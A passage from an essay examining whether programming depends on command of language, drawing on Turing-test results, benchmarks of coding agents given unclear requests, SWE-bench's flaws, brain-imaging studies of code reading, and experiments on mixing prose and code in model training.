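For future tests, Jones and Bergen suggest games lasting an hour or several hours, with experts in AI or psychology as judges. They also propose paying judges for correct verdicts and letting them practise with feedback. It would make sense to run such a test on models newer than ChatGPT 5.2, the most recent in these experiments, and to try each model with and without a persona prompt.

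The extra hours would let a judge ask more questions, and different kinds of questions. The judge could describe an imaginary clinic in the morning, then ask in the afternoon how a new rule about emergency appointments would affect the mother with two children. The judge could also paste in the practice manager's email and ask what she had forgotten to mention. A machine that answered such questions all day as sensibly as the person in the other window would have shown much more understanding than GPT-4.5 did in four replies about its hobbies.

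Expert judges might not ask these questions, however, because their job is to identify the machine, and typing nonsense or trying to override its instructions may be quicker. Better judges could therefore make the test harder to pass without making it a better measure of understanding. An answer about the clinic could give a machine away by being too thorough or by overlooking patients' privacy, but only the second would show a lack of understanding. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask judges to explain each verdict, as Jones and Bergen did, and count misunderstandings separately from other giveaways.

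## How coding systems handle unclear instructions

If programming depends on interpreting unclear requests, a coding agent should do worse when the request is less clear. Researchers can check this by taking a task that the agent can often solve, removing part of the description, and running the same tests on the code it writes. Unlike the Turing test, this requires no judge, and the agent does not have to pretend to be human. In some versions, the agent may also ask questions, as a human programmer would.

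### Removing part of the request

Several of these experiments use SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. An issue is a message in which someone reports a fault in the software or asks for a new feature. The agent gets the issue and the project's code, edits the code, and succeeds if the new version passes a set of tests.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise 500 of these issues so that a reader would understand the general problem but not know enough to solve it. One summary described a method failing on a certain kind of input but didn't name the method. Six models then worked under three conditions: with the full issue, with the summary alone, and with the summary plus instructions to question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full issue.

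All six models solved more issues when they could ask questions than when they had only the summary, and they solved the most with the full issue. When it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its full-issue score. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80 per cent of theirs, Deepseek-v2 reached 59 per cent and Llama 3.1 reached 54 per cent.

Some kinds of missing information may do more harm than others. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested a single model, Seed-OSS 36B, on 700 issues after removing particular kinds of information from each. Its success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. Removing details of the error, such as the message the program printed when it crashed, seemed to hurt most. Removing statements of what the program should have done seemed to hurt less, though the sample was too small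 to be sure of the order. If the order is right, it counts against the language-first argument, because an error message needs far less interpretation than a user's wishes.

The model still solved more than half as many issues as before, partly because an agent can often find missing details by running the code and seeing how it fails. Its training may also have covered them. In the earlier experiment, a model called Qwen 3 Coder received a summary about how a program should read two-digit years. It reviewed the internet standards it could recall and correctly inferred what the developers wanted. An experienced programmer might have reasoned the same way, but the issues and their solutions are public, so a model may have seen the answer in training.

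### One task with a missing number

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had people make 300 tasks unclear, half of them software issues and half questions about databases. Each task has three to five gaps. In one task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database, but the request leaves out how quick a stop has to be.

With invented figures, the full request might be "How many quick pit stops were there? Count a stop as quick if it took less than 23 seconds." The shortened request is just the first sentence. Suppose the database lists six stops, which took 21.4, 22.8, 23.9, 24.6, 26.2 and 43.1 seconds. The agent could write any of these programs:

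| Meaning of "quick" | Condition in the code | Stops counted |
|---|---|---|
| The one in the full request | `seconds < 23` | 2 |
| A round number that the agent guessed | `seconds < 25` | 4 |
| Faster than the average stop, which took 27 seconds | `seconds < 27` | 5 |

All three programs run without errors and print a believable number, but the second and third are wrong, and nothing in the database would show it.

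An adult's knowledge of the world doesn't solve this problem. A racing fan might know that a 43-second stop isn't quick, but couldn't know that the person asking had set the cutoff at 23 seconds rather than 24. Trinh and colleagues rejected gaps that an agent could fill by searching or by a lucky guess, so their tasks test whether the agent recognises that it has to ask. The clinic manager's email also requires the programmer to know some things without asking, such as that patients mustn't see one another's names. This second skill does take an adult's knowledge of life, and these experiments provide much less evidence about it.

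Some evidence suggests that agents can infer much of what a request omits. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) took 75 fully described tasks and had a simulated developer begin each with a short, vague request. Even in their first plans, some of the best models covered more than 80 per cent of the goals in the full description. Another model graded the plans, probably too generously. The goals also concerned existing software that the agents could inspect. The result therefore shows that agents can guess what a programmer would want, which may be easier than guessing what a patient would want.

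### Noticing that something is missing

Many agents begin writing code without asking anything. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and Zhou's group gave agents either a full issue or a summary and let them decide whether to ask questions. When told only to ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44 per cent of the summaries, and Claude Haiku 3.5 asked none for 97 per cent. When the instructions stressed that success depended on asking, Sonnet 4 failed to ask for only 18 per cent of the summaries and rarely asked about a full issue. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions. Llama 3.1, when encouraged to ask, did so almost every time, including for more than 90 per cent of the full issues.

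The gaps in Trinh and colleagues' tasks are harder to spot than those in that experiment's obviously thin summaries, because many appear only once the agent has started work. The researchers tested four models from early 2026 and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. With complete information, the models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database questions and 67 to 85 per cent of the software issues. When the models had to decide for themselves what to ask, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39 per cent of the database questions and 9 per cent of the software issues.

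Those figures understate how well the models noticed gaps. Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps in the database questions, but a task usually had about four, and missing one was enough to fail. If it had a 61 per cent chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, it would find them all in 14 per cent of attempts. Three attempts would raise its chance of succeeding at least once to about 36 per cent, close to the actual result. In the software issues, it found only about a third of the gaps.

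An agent also has to know enough about the job to see that something is missing. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the same database questions without access to the databases, the share of gaps it found dropped from 61 to 11 per cent. A good reader who has never seen the database may not know that "quick" will cause trouble. Similarly, a programmer might not realise that two children can share a phone number until they design the clinic's booking screen.

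### How much asking recovers

An agent that asks for clarification still needs to ask questions the user can answer. One issue in *Asking What Matters* described unwanted spaces in a PDF. GPT-5 asked whether the spaces were typed characters or "TeX glue", the stretchable space inserted by typesetting software. An ordinary user is unlikely to know. CLARITI, a much smaller model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues had trained to ask useful questions, first requested screenshots of the right and wrong output.

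In one test, GPT-5 and CLARITI each put questions to a simulated user, and Seed-OSS 36B used the answers to write the code. Seed-OSS solved 22.4 per cent of the issues without any answers, 35.6 per cent with the answers to GPT-5's questions and 36.8 per cent with the answers to CLARITI's. It solved 41.6 per cent when it had the full issue. GPT-5 asked about five questions per issue and CLARITI three. When CLARITI was trained without a reward for asking questions users could answer, success fell to 24.4 per cent, only slightly better than without any questions.

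Paying clients often want entirely new software, which leaves much more to decide. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and some files, and can ask a simulated client any number of questions. It must then build the software without further help, and it succeeds only if the software passes every test.

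For two of their models, Li and colleagues compared this arrangement with one that allowed no questions and one that supplied all the requirements at the start. The table shows their results alongside those of the other experiments that reported scores for all three conditions.

| Experiment | Model | Full description | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
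| *Asking What Matters* | Seed-OSS 36B, with GPT-5 asking | 42% | 22% | 36% |
| Trinh and colleagues, database questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | Near zero | 39% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software issues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | Near zero | 9% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 6% | 49% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 39% |

The near-zero scores on Trinh and colleagues' tasks are by design, because they discarded any task that models could often solve without asking. The 5 and 6 per cent scores on the freelance jobs should also be interpreted carefully, because Li and colleagues' tests run the finished software and so depend on details such as how to start it and what form its input takes. An agent that couldn't ask about these could build something sensible and still fail. A human client who received the same program might just ask for a small change.

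In the full comparison of nine models, all of which could ask questions, GPT-6 Astra completed the most jobs, at 67 per cent. Claude Opus 5 completed 63 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 60 per cent, close enough that their order could be due to chance. These are high scores for building new software from an incomplete request, though the tasks leave out design work that is hard to judge with tests. The simulated client also answered every question, which most people wouldn't have the patience to do. Li and colleagues didn't give the tasks to human freelancers, so it isn't clear how far 67 per cent falls short of a professional's score.

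### Understanding the answer and still getting it wrong

The models mostly understood what the client told them. Li and colleagues gave each model a separate set of questions about what the client wanted. When the client had fully explained a requirement missing from the original request, the models got it wrong only 3 to 6 per cent of the time, though they sometimes gave an incomplete answer. The bigger problem was that they stopped asking the client questions too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only a third to a half of the missing requirements.

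Even a correct understanding doesn't guarantee correct code. In one task, the program had to report an error if its historical data was in the wrong format, but return an empty result if the data was in the right format and empty. GPT-5.6 Luna explained this rule correctly, but its program began by converting its input into a list, which turned an empty object of the wrong type into a valid empty list. The program then returned an empty result instead of reporting an error. Better conversational skill would not have fixed this, since the model had already interpreted the instruction correctly.

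Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar pattern when the simulated developer kept adding requirements. Opus 4.8 solved 51 per cent of the tasks when it had the full description from the start and 27 per cent when it received the requirements gradually. GPT-5.5 fell from 48 to 25 per cent. Another model sorted 287 failures, drawn from all the models tested, by cause. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third, while misunderstandings and bad assumptions together made up about 14 per cent. In another 12 per cent, the simulated developer had never mentioned the requirement.

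More conversation can make a coding agent's results worse. When Li and colleagues let agents keep asking questions while they wrote the code, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49 to 26 per cent and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39 to 13 per cent. Forgetting what a client said earlier may explain the drop. That is a serious fault in a programmer, but it isn't a failure to understand English. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new requirements. Rich and Waters thought programming had to be a continual dialogue, because users find out what they want as they go. These agents did better when they looked at the files, asked their questions and then built the software without interruption. That approach is a poor fit for a manager who changes the requirements partway through.

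### How benchmarks removed unclear requests

SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known measure of AI programming, deliberately left out most unclear instructions. In 2024, OpenAI created it by having experts rate each SWE-bench issue from 0 to 3 by how much information was missing. One expert complained that an issue about deleting database records left out which relationships between records the software lost. OpenAI dropped issues that were too vague or had invalid tests and published the remaining 500.

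Screening out the unclear requests made sense if the aim was to measure coding, since a model shouldn't lose marks for failing to guess what someone meant. But a high score on SWE-bench Verified shows how well a model programs after people have removed those requests. The language-first argument is about the removed requests, so even a perfect score might not refute it.

Even the screened tasks contained unstated requirements. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company was abandoning the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so OpenAI examined the problems its models often failed, which made up 27.6 per cent of the set. At least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in training.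 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated in an audit that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too. Some of the tasks in the experiments with unclear requests come from that benchmark. The broken tasks matter less in these experiments because Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that models could solve with full information, and Raghavendra and colleagues used the same tests for full and gradual descriptions, so a broken test lowers both scores. However, broken tests do mean that a score of 50 per cent with a full description understates the quality of the programming.

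A test that rejects a working solution is in effect enforcing a requirement that the issue left out. Even Goodenough and Gerhart's careful specification for arranging words in lines had ambiguities, so it isn't surprising that hundreds of hurried messages from people who wanted a fault fixed in much larger programs are ambiguous too.

### Standards that nobody puts in the request

Code that passes every test can still be unacceptable to the maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to merge into it. They expect a change to follow the project's style, come with its own tests and be easy for others to maintain. People who report bugs seldom mention these expectations.

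*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared two standards for judging agents' code on 18 real tasks from two large projects. METR ran the developers' tests on the code, then had people check whether a maintainer could merge it without substantial extra work. The reviewers looked for missing functions, too few tests, poor documentation, bad formatting and other problems with code quality. Agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but wasn't ready to use.

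METR (2026) followed this in March with a larger comparison, in which four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. According to a summary on daily.dev, they would have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions about human code either, so METR also had them review human-written changes and adjusted for the inconsistency. The agents' adjusted merge rate was still only about half their benchmark score. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor quality, but others for breaking unrelated code or failing to do the main job.

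METR adds that the comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might also fix many of the problems. If so, some of the agents' failures came from not knowing the standard, which is closer to the pit-stop problem than to a lack of skill.

Unlike a client's wishes, though, many of a project's standards are visible in the project itself. If every existing function has a short description above it, a programmer can see without asking anyone that a new function should have one too. But the programmer can't learn from the clinic's code how many appointments the manager wants to keep for emergencies. An agent's failure to follow a project's style is therefore weak evidence that programming depends on language, even though the request didn't mention the style.

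Newer benchmarks try to include these standards in the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that tests whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. The agent gets a single issue from a real project and works alone, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by a maintainer, including whether the change follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

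Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. A low score on a benchmark like this wouldn't by itself show how much unstated standards matter, because the tasks are also hard in other ways. It would help to know how many of the rejected changes passed all the tests, and how many an agent could fix after reading one comment from the maintainer.

### Clear requests that are hard to check

Some work is difficult for current models even when the request is clear. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of whether agents could do AI research on their own, frontier agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected every paper without hesitation.

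Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found a similar weakness in November. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The models presumably understood every word of "Design a useful evaluation", but they lacked judgement about which evaluations were worth having. Adding a number would clarify "quick pit stops", but it wouldn't have fixed the request from METR's staff. The same problem could arise at the clinic, where somebody may have to decide that text-message reminders would help more than online booking, and a programmer who understands everything the manager says could still recommend the wrong system.

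Newsroom America relays a common explanation for the gap: developers train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding results that a computer can check. This works well for code and mathematics but badly for choosing a research direction. The same explanation could apply to asking questions. SWE-bench gives no credit for a good question, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks. When Trinh and colleagues instead rewarded a model for finding gaps in its instructions with relevant questions, it found more gaps and completed more tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other, so the model seems to have learned something more general than a list of things to ask about databases.

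### Where the language argument holds

The experiments support the language-first argument for one part of programming, finding out what somebody wants. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 of 100 jobs when it had no client to ask, and 75 of the same 100 when it had all the requirements. The argument is much weaker for the rest of the work. Unclear language didn't cause GPT-5.6 Luna's mistake with the empty list, and it doesn't affect a search for a faster sorting routine, where an evaluator checks every candidate.

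It also matters how much language a programmer needs to find out what somebody wants. Balzer's SAFE could detect a missing rule in 1977 but had no way to ask for it. CLARITI, which uses a model with only 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), can ask questions about as well as GPT-5. It would be surprising if such a small model could also convince a skilled judge for a whole day that it was human. Its questions about screenshots and software versions require little knowledge of human life, though questions about software for a clinic would require more.

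All of these agents rely on language models trained on huge amounts of human writing, so the experiments can't show how a programmer without that background would perform. They do give some idea of what a modest command of language doesn't provide. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that CLARITI was worse than GPT-5 at finding gaps that only a deep understanding of the code would reveal. It needed more programming knowledge to identify the right questions in those cases.

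## Whether language skill and programming skill can come apart

If programming requires language, no person or machine without language should be able to program. Experiments with today's coding agents can't test this, but two other kinds of evidence come closer. Neuroscientists have studied which parts of the brain people use to read code, and AI developers have compared models trained on different amounts of prose and code.

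### Reading code in a brain scanner

Understanding and producing language depends on a set of brain areas, mostly on the left side, called the language network. Another set, the multiple demand network, is active on both sides during many kinds of hard mental work, such as arithmetic or holding things in memory. If people read programs the way they read sentences, reading code should activate the language network.

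Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, tested this with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Twenty-four adults read short programs in Python, and 19 read programs in ScratchJr, a language for young children that uses pictures instead of text. They predicted what each program would do. For example, a program might set `a` to 4 and `b` to `a + 3`, then print `b`. The participants also solved problems that described the same kinds of operations in English sentences, which let the researchers separate the work of reading code from the work of doing the calculation. As a baseline, everyone read strings of made-up words.

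The table shows how much stronger the response to code was than the response to the other material. A minus sign means the response to code was weaker.

| Network | Code compared with | Python | ScratchJr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple demand | English problems | +1.03 | +1.38 |
| Multiple demand | Made-up words | +2.17 | +1.23 |
| Language | English problems | −0.98 | −0.99 |
| Language | Made-up words | +0.78 | +0.15 (could be chance) |

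So people read code mainly with the multiple demand network. The language network also responded to Python, but its rise above baseline was a little under half its rise for the English problems. English words in the code don't seem to explain this response. Ivanova and colleagues had replaced the English names with Japanese ones in half of the Python programs, and this made no difference, even for the 18 participants who knew no Japanese. They thought the language network was most likely responding to the content of the problems rather than to the code itself.

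Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 expert programmers, who averaged 11 years of experience. They identified the brain areas that responded more to real Python functions than to scrambled ones, then checked which other tasks activated those areas. Code overlapped most with formal logic. Its overlap with language was low, varied a lot between people, and exceeded chance in only half of the participants.

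The separation between language and code isn't quite clean. Code's overlap with language was not statistically different from its overlap with mathematics, which nobody suggests is irrelevant to programming. The more a participant's language activity favoured the left side of the brain, the more their code activity did too, and differences in one accounted for 66 per cent of the differences in the other. This could reflect how people learn to program, or just how each person's brain is organised.

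*Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code* reports that researchers could use brain activity to identify what category of code a programmer was looking at, and did so more accurately for more skilled programmers. The areas involved were spread over the frontal, parietal and temporal parts of the brain, some of them near where language areas usually lie. But the exact position of the language network differs from person to person, which is why Ivanova and colleagues located it separately in each participant instead of relying on anatomy.

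Both 2020 experiments tested only the reading of programs a few lines long. Writing code may be different, but the limited evidence points the same way. According to the review *Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use*, Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that brain activity was quite dissimilar when people wrote code and when they wrote prose. Writing code drew on right-hemisphere areas involved in spatial ability and planning.

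### What people can do after losing language

Brain damage can show whether a person can manage a task without certain brain areas, whereas a scan shows only which areas are active during the task. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Some of these people can barely understand or form a sentence, yet they can still solve mathematical problems, reason logically and work out what causes what. The New York Times (2024) describes one kind of test in which people with aphasia, shown 123 and 321, can recognise that 456 should be followed by 654.

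Mathematics and logic are close to programming, so a programmer with aphasia could probably still read and write some code. But the review doesn't describe such a programmer, and a single well-documented case would be stronger evidence here than another brain scan. The review's evidence on code comes from scans, including those in a study by Ivanova and colleagues that Fedorenko also worked on.

The review also reports that people with severe aphasia can still understand what somebody else believes and make sound judgements about objects and events. A programmer who lost her language might therefore still know that patients mustn't see one another's names, but she couldn't read the clinic manager's email or ask what "some slots" meant. The language-first argument doesn't separate a command of language from knowledge of the world, but in adults the knowledge can survive the loss of language.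 A machine that had the knowledge but couldn't converse would need another way to find out what the manager wanted.

People can also speak fluently even though their reasoning is impaired. Fedorenko and colleagues cite genetic conditions that cause intellectual disability but leave language close to typical, and brain injuries that damage reasoning but not speech. At least in people, then, fluent conversation is poor evidence of an ability to solve problems.

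The New York Times reports that the linguist Noam Chomsky and others reject the review's larger thesis that language is for communication. That dispute is mostly about the purpose of language, and it doesn't change what the patients could do in the tests.

### Learning to program

Nearly all of these patients learned mathematics before they lost their language. Their abilities show that a skill can survive the loss of language, but not that anyone could learn it without language. Some evidence comes from deaf children whose parents don't know sign language, and who may go years with hardly any language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that such people can still learn mathematics and reason in complex ways, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. It is unknown whether they could learn to program without first acquiring a language.

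Among people who have language, those with a talent for it tend to learn to program faster. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2020), 36 adults with no programming experience took ten 45-minute Python lessons on Codecademy, a website that teaches coding. Beforehand, they took tests of foreign-language aptitude, skill with numbers and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Afterwards, they had half an hour to program a game of rock, paper, scissors.

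| Measure | Correlation with speed of learning | Correlation with quality of the finished program |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Language aptitude | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Skill with numbers | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The study's best-known result is that language aptitude explained 43.1 per cent of the variation in learning speed and skill with numbers only 6.1 per cent. But the two measures' correlations with learning speed are almost equal, and the large gap comes from the statistical method, which adds one measure at a time and counts only the variation that earlier measures haven't explained. People who are good with languages are often good with numbers too, and the variation that both could explain was counted under language aptitude. The sample was also small, and with 36 learners a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.28 to 0.75.

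The results were different for the quality of the finished program, where fluid reasoning explained 50.1 per cent of the variation, language aptitude added 8.7 per cent, and skill with numbers added nothing beyond the other measures. Prat and colleagues concluded that learning to program and writing programs depend on somewhat different abilities.

This is more consistent with the brain scans than it may seem. Someone learning Python reads in English that a loop repeats an instruction. She has to understand this explanation and remember which symbol does what, and the aptitude test largely measures that kind of memory. Once she has written a few hundred loops, she no longer needs the explanation. Ivanova and colleagues found no areas specific to code outside the multiple demand network, and inferred that the network also stores what programmers know about code. They thought language might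 well play a part in learning to program, even if programmers don't need it later to read code.

*Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations* compares programming to reading and writing, which people have to be taught, unlike their native language, which they pick up largely without instruction. By that comparison, programming would depend on language because people learn it through lessons, which require language.

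None of this shows that learning to program requires an adult's command of language. All 36 of Prat's participants were native English speakers who could presumably have passed a Turing test. The study compares people with different aptitudes for learning foreign languages, so it can't show how someone with no language would do. It also provides little evidence about machines that learn without lessons, as AlphaDev did by playing a game that rewarded faster code.

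### Training models on prose, code or both

Developers can control how much language a model sees before it learns to program, which nobody could do with a child. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at OpenAI built Codex, an early model for writing code. The team expected it to help if they started from GPT-3, which already had a good command of English, and then trained it on Python. Models that started from GPT-3 learned faster, but to the team's surprise, they ended up no better than models trained from scratch.

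The paper also shows that fluent English alone did little for programming. HumanEval, the test it used, has 164 short problems, each with an English description and tests to check the answer. A GPT-3 model with 12 billion parameters solved none of them. After training on code, a model of the same size solved 28.8 per cent on its first attempt.

Two years later, Meta got a different result. *Code Llama (2023)* describes a family of coding models that Meta built by taking Llama 2, which it had trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and training it on another 500 billion, mostly code. For comparison, Meta also trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same 500 billion tokens. By the end, that model predicted text only as well as the one built on Llama 2 had about halfway through, and the gap was still growing.

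Chen and colleagues suggested that prior training might not have helped Codex because they had so much code. That can't be the whole explanation, since prior training helped Code Llama even though it then trained on 500 billion tokens, five times as many as Codex. A more likely reason for Code Llama's advantage is that it started from Llama 2, which had already learned from about 80 billion tokens of code as well as prose. The comparison therefore shows that 2 trillion tokens of extra training are useful, but not how much of the benefit came from the prose.

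*Scaling Laws for Code (2025)* separates the two more carefully by comparing models trained on code alone with models trained on mixtures containing 30 or 70 per cent natural language. Natural language helped when code was scarce. With about 18 tokens of code per parameter, a mixture with 30 per cent natural language was better than code alone, but only for models with fewer than 100 million parameters. With larger models or more code, training on code alone worked better. This broadly supports the result from Codex and suggests that natural language is mainly a substitute for code that developers don't have. It doesn't directly contradict the result from Code Llama, which learned from natural language first and code afterwards instead of from both at once.

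*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code (2026)* supports the same advice about data. In its experiment, an automatic method for choosing training data soon cut the source most similar to the target code to less than 5 per cent of the mixture. The resulting model did worse than all three models trained on comparable fixed mixtures.

Several groups have asked the reverse question, whether code helps with language. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models with 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Some were trained first on code, or on an even mix of code and text, and then on mostly text. These models scored 8 to 9 per cent higher on natural-language reasoning than models trained only on text. The version that started with the even mix also scored about 4 per cent higher on world knowledge.

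Too much code lowered scores on world knowledge, however. A model that switched to text scored 22 per cent higher on world knowledge than one trained on an even mix of code and text throughout, but it was much worse at programming. Switching to text lowered the coding score by roughly a third in the smaller models and by 43 to 46 per cent in the larger ones. Coding scores rose steadily as Aryabumi and colleagues raised the share of code from zero to 100 per cent. The models trained only on code scored highest, though they should have done badly if programming depended on first acquiring a broad command of language.

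Later work has adjusted these results without overturning them. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws (2025)*, which pooled data from many existing models, estimates that 15 to 25 per cent code is best for reasoning in natural language, compared with Aryabumi and colleagues' estimate of 25 per cent. A survey, *Code to Think, Think to Code (2025)*, agrees that code in early training improves general reasoning but reports that the best mixture depends on the subject. In practice, developers of general models use less code than that. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior (2026)* lists the training data of three recent open models, and code makes up 6 to 12 per cent of it. Companies want one model that can do everything, so they usually train it in both language and programming, whether or not either skill depends on the other.

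Source code is full of English, so a model trained only on code is not evidence that programming can be learned without language. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code (2026)* describes SantaCoder, a model trained almost entirely on source code. Its training data still contained natural language in comments, in the short descriptions that programmers attach to functions, and in descriptive names such as `find_first_free_slot`. The versions of Codex trained from scratch must have learned some English this way, because the problems they had to solve were written in it.

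These comparisons show that a model can program without an adult's broad experience of prose, at least on short, clear problems, but not that it can program without any language at all. To test that, researchers could strip out the comments, replace every name with an arbitrary symbol, and state each problem as a list of inputs and correct outputs. AlphaDev comes close to such a test, but only for tiny routines.

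### The best talker and the best coder

The released model that is best at conversation isn't always the best at programming. GPT-4.5, which later passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test, is one example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (February 2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet", and testers usually preferred its answers to GPT-4o's. But it scored far below o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software issues that OpenAI had screened for clarity. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which GPT-4.5 didn't do.

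| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Lancer Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 38.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 30.7% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 61.0% | 10.8% |

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also beat GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 62.3 per cent, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet*. The article puts deep research, an OpenAI system based on the reasoning model o3, about 30 points above GPT-4.5. OpenAI later replaced GPT-4.5 with the cheaper GPT-4.1, which made notable gains over GPT-4o in coding, according to *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini*.

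The order is reversed on SWE-Lancer, which also uses real software engineering work: GPT-4.5 scored three times as high as o3-mini. OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was better at following what users intend, and a supporter of the language-first argument might say that this explains its higher score. But GPT-4.5 was also much larger and had more knowledge, and the scores don't show which of these differences mattered. Which model is better at coding depends on the test, so it would be too strong to claim that o3-mini was simply the better programmer.

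The comparison is weaker still on conversation, because Jones and Bergen didn't test o3-mini. GPT-4.5 needed a persona prompt to pass, and o3-mini might also have done well with the right prompt. It wasn't known for humanlike conversation, but we can't infer a test result from that reputation.

If GPT-4.5 was the better talker and o3-mini the better programmer, at least on SWE-bench Verified, then improving a model's conversation doesn't reliably improve its code, and Turing test scores would be a poor guide to choosing a model for programming. Programming would still need some language skill, since o3-mini had to read each software issue in English before it could fix anything. But it could require only a certain level, which both models had already passed, just as an airline pilot has to be able to read but needn't be the company's best reader to be its best pilot. The difference in the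 models' programming could then come from something else, such as practice at long chains of reasoning.

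## Which ability came first, and what that means as a warning

Which ability came first depends on which stages of each you compare. Machines could write short programs before they could pass a five-minute Turing test, but they passed that test before they could do a day's programming on their own.

### What forecasters expected

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that only a generally intelligent program would ever beat everyone at chess, and that it might prefer to talk about poetry. Eighteen years later, Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion by searching enormous numbers of positions. The idea that a machine must be able to converse before it can program is a similar guess. Programming, like chess, might have a narrow solution, though it requires much more knowledge of the world.

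Experts on general AI have disagreed about the order of such milestones. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, asked 21 people at a 2009 conference when AI would pass a Turing test, match a third-grade schoolchild, do Nobel-quality science and become superhuman. Nobody expected the superhuman stage to come before the others, but respondents agreed little about the order of the rest. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, quote some of the reasons. One expert thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test also has to hide its superiority. Another thought a machine might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a child.

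The median respondent gave AI a 10 per cent chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. GPT-4.5's pass in 2025 looks early by that standard, but the researchers told respondents who asked which Turing test was meant to think of a one-hour version, since chatbots might pass a five-minute one by cheating. The survey had no programming milestone, but one respondent predicted that computers would do the work of programmers, doctors and lawyers for pennies an hour within thirty years, about when the median respondent expected a Turing test pass.

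Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, has two questions that define general AI by a Turing test together with other tasks. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner competition's silver medal
- answer at least 90 per cent of a set of Winograd schemas correctly
- do better than three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
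- explore the whole first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

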